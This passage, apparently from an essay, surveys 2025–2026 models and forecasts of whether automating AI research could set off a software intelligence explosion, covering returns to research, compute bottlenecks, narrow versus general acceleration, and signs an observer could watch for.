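General learning matters because it helps keep $t$ high. Suppose agents have learned to tune existing training methods, and $t$ is 1 while there is plenty to tune. When the easy gains run out, progress depends on inventing new methods, which the agents have not practised. If $t$ then falls to 0.25, each doubling takes 19% longer than the one before. Agents that learn unfamiliar kinds of research quickly would be less likely to slow down at this point.

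### What the published models estimate

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a similar model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine AI researchers that write papers to improve efficiency. Each time efficiency doubles, twice as many researchers can run on the same hardware. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and then 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5 months and so on, and efficiency in the model reaches infinity after eight months.

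Eth and Davidson summarise this with a number $r$, which is how many times software doubles for each doubling of the total research done so far. Progress accelerates after full automation if $r$ is above 1. In the equation above, $r$ corresponds to $c/b$, so the table assumes an $r$ of 2. Eth and Davidson assume that automated researchers can do every research task and that all gains in software increase the researchers' output. If only a fraction $t$ of the gains transfers into research, the condition for acceleration becomes $rt > 1$.

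Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report central estimates of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that, if $r$ stayed in this range and there were no other bottlenecks, progress would become ten times as fast within about 1.5 years of full automation. But progress would accelerate only if more than 83% of the gains transferred at the low end of the range, or more than 53% at the high end. If 60% transferred, $rt$ would be between 0.72 and 1.14, so it would be unclear from these estimates whether progress would speed up or fizzle out.

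Computing power adds to the uncertainty because historical estimates of $r$ come from years when researchers had more and more chips for experiments. Eth and Davidson's best guess is 1 to 4 from the historical data, but 0.5 to 2 if hardware stays fixed. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, the essay behind Chan and colleagues' range, also includes a calculation in which compute bottlenecks cut the returns by a factor of about three, to below 1. Whitfill and Wu fitted two models to data from four laboratories in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and got conflicting results. Nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data suggest that an explosion from software alone is impossible, according to Chan and colleagues.

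In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask how close current AI is to the threshold where progress sustains its own acceleration. Progress crosses that threshold if the product of three quantities is above 1: the return to research effort, the increase in research effort that better AI brings, and the increase in AI capability that better algorithms bring. They estimate the first quantity at 1 and the third at 6.5, measuring capability with Epoch's index. The second then has to be more than $1/6.5$, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research at least 15% more productive.

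The actual figure seems to have been lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more on the index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that using Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues combine these figures to get an average productivity gain of about 9% per point, though they think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Recent gains may have been above this average. If the first eight points had raised productivity by just 10% in total, the last eight would have added about 17% each, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain, because it assumes that research effort triples every year. If effort has been growing fivefold a year, the return to it is lower and the threshold rises to about 23%.

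In METR's companion note *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham discuss several ways an acceleration could fizzle out. They do not find overwhelming evidence for any of them, and conclude that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out a limit that many economic models leave out. Each round of self-improvement takes time, and growth cannot become infinite at a fixed date unless that time rapidly approaches zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential. Suppose each generation of AI takes a month, and the first improves software by a factor of 2, the second by 4, the third by 8 and the fourth by 16. After four months the total gain is a factor of 1,024, and if this pattern continues, the gain is still finite at every later date. Training runs currently take three months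 or more, so much shorter rounds would require faster training or changes that need no new training run.

### Can AI research race ahead of everything else?

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish a narrow capability, which improves algorithms, from a broad one, which produces economic value. Of the two, only the narrow capability appears in the condition for algorithmic progress to keep accelerating. Whether broad capability also accelerates depends on how its benefit from better algorithms changes over time.

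Suppose each 1% improvement in algorithmic efficiency raises the growth rate of efficiency by 0.2%, but makes further efficiency gains contribute 0.3% less to broad capability. After ten doublings of efficiency, algorithms would be improving four times as fast as at the start, but broad capability would be growing only half as fast. An AI company could then see an explosion in its own research while progress slowed in most of the economy.

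A narrow acceleration may also be short. Suppose a training run spends 50 hours on one process and 50 on another, and AI can improve only the second. Making the second process ten times as fast cuts the run from 100 hours to 55. Even if it took no time, the run would still take 50 hours. Cunningham and colleagues call such a short acceleration a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a finished model run faster, and less in designing new architectures.

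In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026), who writes about training language models, expects such losses throughout AI research. Lambert says the explosive loop depends on three assumptions: models can keep improving themselves, each improvement leads to a bigger one, and friction doesn't build up. Lambert accepts that models will become central to AI development but thinks friction will break these assumptions, so that progress looks more linear than exponential.

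Lambert's first friction is that "automatable research is too narrow". An agent can lower a model's error on a test set, but a model with lower error isn't always more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together, which requires balancing many measures at once. In post-training, Lambert puts over 90% of the difficulty in the last 1–3% of performance, especially in reaching it without damaging the model's other abilities. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps pick apples and may clear the low branches very quickly, then slow down.

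The evidence since March is mixed. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, which is more than a straight line would predict but could be temporary. The ignition test showed no clear sign that a better research agent was better at improving itself, which fits Lambert's doubts. Part of the disagreement is also about the scale used to measure progress. On Epoch's index, ten times as much computing power adds about 15 points, so a straight line already means exponential growth in the combined effect of computing power and better methods.

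### How general learning could follow from narrow research

Narrow research agents might discover a general way of learning without being general learners themselves, since, as Chalmers points out, a system can create others with abilities it lacks. Cunningham and colleagues imagine a system that is only trying to raise benchmark scores but finds an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps updating its weights during use. Narrow progress could then quickly turn into broad progress.

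Three conditions would make such a discovery more likely. First, better ways of learning have to exist, and they probably do, since people learn from far less text than language models. Second, the agents have to try them, but an agent under pressure for a quick gain will usually tune the existing method instead. Third, the tests have to measure what the new method does better. If every test allows unlimited training data, a method that needs a hundredth of the data may not score any higher.

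Narrow progress could also make AI systems more broadly capable without improving how they learn. More efficient training lets developers build larger models with the same chips, and larger models tend to be better at many things. Agents could also build training tasks for one field after another, as Drexler describes. This works best where a computer can check the answers. Chan and colleagues expect progress in fields such as biology to depend more on slow, noisy or costly feedback from the real world.

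Chan and colleagues note that AI may become superhuman in narrow fields long before it does so generally, which would give society more time to respond. But a long narrow phase could also make the later jump to general ability more abrupt. They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of such researchers. If general learning ability arrived after that, this large AI workforce would already be available to improve it.

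### Forecasts in 2026

Most of the forecasts concern the automation of AI research rather than general learning. Chan and colleagues report tentative extrapolations in which, by mid-2028, AI can carry out research projects that take months. They think full automation within a few years deserves to be taken seriously. Cunningham and colleagues report that in May, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. In a simple model by Kwa, listed in METR's *Notes*, AI research reaches 99% automation in about 2032.

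Fewer forecasts address acceleration directly. In August 2025, METR asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) about "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms. The median expert gave a 20% chance that its growth rate would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. They answered before AI wrote most of the leading laboratories' code, so their estimates may be out of date.

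Ord is more sceptical, and said in a July 2026 interview with Wiblin that recursive self-improvement would probably not set off an intelligence explosion and that artificial general intelligence could easily be more than a decade away. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists mistakes that include treating AI research as mere hill-climbing, in which researchers keep raising a known score, and confusing intelligence with capability.

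These forecasts can be compatible. If gains stay mostly within AI research, machines could do nearly all of that research by 2030 and still learn most other jobs slowly. If research skill requires general learning, or leads to it, the early dates for automating AI research also imply early dates for general AI.

### What an observer would see

If gains don't feed back into AI research, scores rise on particular tasks, but the pace of research still depends on the number of researchers and chips. Developers have to keep adding both to keep progress steady. If capability rose at a constant rate while spending tripled every year, that would not be evidence of self-sustaining growth.

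If gains feed back only into AI research, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance would fall at an accelerating rate that extra staff and chips could not fully explain. Software, mathematics and other easily checked work would improve quickly, while work with slow or unclear feedback would lag. Each new field would still need its own data and training tasks. AI companies would hold much of the evidence, which is why Chan and colleagues want them to report AI's share of research contributions and the growth in algorithmic efficiency.

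If general learning improves, the clearest sign would be that systems need less experience to master something new. Developers would spend less on preparing them for each additional field. Systems would do well in fields that nobody had built training tasks for, and would improve more between their first job and their hundredth.

Tests on known tasks could miss that change completely. Suppose an old training method needs 10,000 examples to make a model competent in a new field, and a new method needs 100. The developer already has 100,000 examples for every field in its benchmarks, so both methods produce models that score 90%. But in a new field that produces 1,000 examples a week, gathering enough data takes ten weeks for the old method and less than a day for the new one.

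Most tests also start each attempt with a fresh copy of the system, so they would not detect a successor that performs as well as its predecessor on the first day but far better a month later.

Tests of unfamiliar tasks are better at detecting such a jump, but only until systems master them. GPT-6.2 Astra has reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a special setup, so a system that learned the games in half as many steps might get the same score.
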